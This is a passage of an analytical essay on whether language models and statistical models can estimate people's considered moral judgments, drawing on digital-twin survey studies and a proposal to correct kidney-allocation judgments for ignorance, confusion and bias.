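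The twins' mistakes are relevant to considered judgment because many look like improvements. About 10% of people knew how many African countries are in the United Nations, compared with 98.8% of their twins. About 45% of people said they would refuse a vaccine that had a 5% chance of killing them but would protect them from a flu with a 10% chance of killing them, compared with only 4% of the twins.

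Anyone who looked up the number of countries would agree with the twins. The vaccine question is harder. Refusals were just as common three weeks later, so they are unlikely to be mostly noise. Many people might accept the vaccine after thinking about the numbers, but others might still object to a death caused by something they chose to take. Toubia and colleagues did not ask anyone to reflect and answer again, so a developer can't claim that the twin is a more thoughtful version of the person. It may only be giving the language model's default answer.

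*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested the same twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, many of them on material that could not have been in the language model's training data. The twins' accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 62.9% for random answers. Simulations given only demographic facts were about as accurate as the twins. The twins were better than these simulations at ranking people, but the average correlation between their answers and those of their human counterparts was only about 0.20.

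This result is much less encouraging than Park and colleagues', for several possible reasons. Peng and colleagues used an older language model, GPT-4.1, and often asked about situations unlike those in the original questionnaires. Their measure of accuracy is also insensitive to individual differences. For one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, adding personal information raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%. A test of considered judgment should therefore report both correlation and accuracy. A press release about the later published version, Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, lists hyper-rationality and stereotyping among five distortions in the twins.

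All three studies measure how well a model reproduces ordinary survey answers and choices. To apply the test to considered judgment, researchers would have to collect many considered verdicts. In the invented budget, the formula fitted to 50 considered ratings has an error of 0.12, and the uncorrected fast formula has an error of 0.25. Each held-out considered rating adds noise with a variance of 1, so the analyst would see average errors of about 1.12 and 1.25. The analyst would need several hundred held-out ratings to tell these apart reliably, more than were used for training. The same ratings can test many models, but a developer who trains an assistant against the model needs fresh verdicts on the answers that the assistant learns to produce.

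### Whether removing noise is enough

Some would argue that a model of a person's policy is good enough, even if all the data are fast judgments. The policy is the person's own, and the slips the model removes are mistakes by that person's own standards. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* makes the related argument that people often fall short of moral principles they consciously hold. Reflection may also change very little. In the kidney-allocation data, answers that took at least nine seconds were no more stable than quicker ones. A developer can also remove noise without deciding what counts as good reflection.

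This argument is convincing where the shift is small. The kidney data don't show that the shift is small, because nine seconds allows little reflection and a person can give a stable answer that they would reject after more thought. Fast judgments alone can't show whether there is a shift, since they look the same either way.

That is also the best argument for the opposite view, that only data from actual reflection is good enough. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* adds a comparison with image recognition, where a network can outperform the workers who labelled its training images, even on blurry pictures, because enough of their labels were correct. But if most quick judgments about a moral question are wrong, a network has no correct pattern to recover from them. A language model can estimate what people would think on reflection, but the vaccine question shows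 how it may give its own answer instead.

The strict version of this view goes too far. Excluding the 5,000 fast ratings in the invented budget would waste most of the available information, since they reduce the error from 0.12 to 0.025 when the shift is constant. The weaker claim that some considered judgments are necessary is hard to deny, because without them nobody can estimate the shift or test a correction for it.

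A third group would object to treating a person's exceptions as errors at all. *AI Moral Enhancement* argues that consistency is not always a virtue in moral judgment. Killing in self-defence breaks the same rule as killing for gain but deserves a different verdict, and Rosa Parks was justified in breaking the law by refusing to give up her bus seat in 1955. A model that learned only the general rule would treat such exceptions as noise. People who might be subject to such models share the concern. Cousins and colleagues quote a participant in another kidney allocation study who worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might have different priorities.

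The residual can be the same whether the officer had a reason to depart from the formula or made a mistake. Asking her to reconsider the files with the largest residuals would help to separate the two. If half of the variance in her residuals is noise, a rating that was 14 points below the formula will be only about 7 points below it on average when she rates the file again. If she stays 14 points below and gives a reason, such as plagiarism in a letter, the analyst can add the reason to the formula or leave such cases to her. She might also stand by a prejudice, so the analyst can ask whether she would apply her stated reason to other applicants and check whether she does.

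Keeping exceptions is therefore compatible with removing noise, as long as someone has time to examine them. But the value of some exceptions is a poor reason to keep every residual. For most judges, a model of their judgments is more accurate than they are or about as accurate, which would not happen if the residuals mainly reflected good reasons.

### Correcting moral judgments for ignorance and bias

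In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a way to estimate what people would conclude under better conditions. In their example, a hospital wakes a transplant surgeon at 3 a.m. because a donor has died, and he has a few minutes to decide which patient will get the kidney. He is still groggy, has no time to read the charts, and presumably likes some patients more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want an AI system that could tell him what he would decide if he were informed, rational and impartial.

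They would first ask the public and medical staff which features of patients should and should not affect the decision. After removing ambiguous and duplicate features, they would ask each participant to choose between pairs of patients whose features conflict, or to flip a coin, and fit a model to that participant's choices. These steps are judgmental bootstrapping. They would then go further by measuring how ignorance, confusion and bias affect the choices and adjusting the model's predictions accordingly.

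| Source of error | How they would measure it |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | Give participants different amounts of information and see whether their choices change |
| Confusion | Describe patients by three, six or nine features and see whether the weights change |
| Bias | Compare how often otherwise similar patients of different races get the kidney |
| Order and wording | Present the same choice in different ways |

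The idea of correcting for ignorance comes from Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would find the death penalty unacceptable if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study as confirming this. They argue that the corrections don't impose outside values, because people themselves criticize others for judging out of ignorance or prejudice. Nearly everyone in their preliminary surveys agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney.

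Each experiment estimates one part of the shift in the decomposition. As in the invented budget, the correction works only if the effect is similar across cases or follows a pattern that the researchers have found. It must also be the effect on the person or group whose judgment is being corrected. Marshall was making a claim about the public, so he needed average effects. The average effect of information on other people could be badly wrong for the surgeon, who would have to judge many cases under several conditions to provide an estimate of his own.

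The corrections can also conflict. Telling participants more about each patient reduces ignorance, but it also gives them more features to consider, which is how Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to create confusion. If a participant starts to care about a patient's dependents only when the description has nine features, the participant may be better informed or overloaded. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that confusion is hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to context. In one of their examples, having many children counts in a patient's favour, but may not if the patient has been convicted of child abuse.

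Someone has to decide what counts as bias before it can be removed. Participants disagreed about whether mental health, a criminal record or the number of dependents should matter, so some would think a model that ignores criminal records corrects a prejudice, while others would think it discards a legitimate reason. The researchers' lists of features also depend on surveys that take participants only a few minutes, so fast judgments help determine which features the considered judgments can take into account. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg try to limit this problem by adding features from moral philosophy and having new participants check the lists.

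Hiding a feature doesn't fully remove its influence either. For example, a postcode can reveal a patient's likely race and wealth. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would therefore keep data on race to measure and correct any influence that remains.

Even accurately predicting idealized judgments might not be enough. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that most evaluations check whether a model's verdicts match people's, which may not adequately test moral reasoning. A model could match every verdict in a test but rely on reasons that fail in the next case. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg prefer features that people recognize as reasons, which partly addresses this problem because the surgeon could see which considerations produced the prediction.

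Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat an idealized judgment as evidence about what is right, which could be mistaken. The surgeon would still decide, but if the system's judgment differed from his, he would have a reason to think again, or to consult the ethics committee if there was time. The system doesn't need to be right every time, only often enough to justify a few minutes of reconsideration. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all of their proposed corrections. The most direct test would be to have surgeons reconsider past decisions with full charts and plenty of time, and see whether the corrected model predicts their new judgments better than the uncorrected one.
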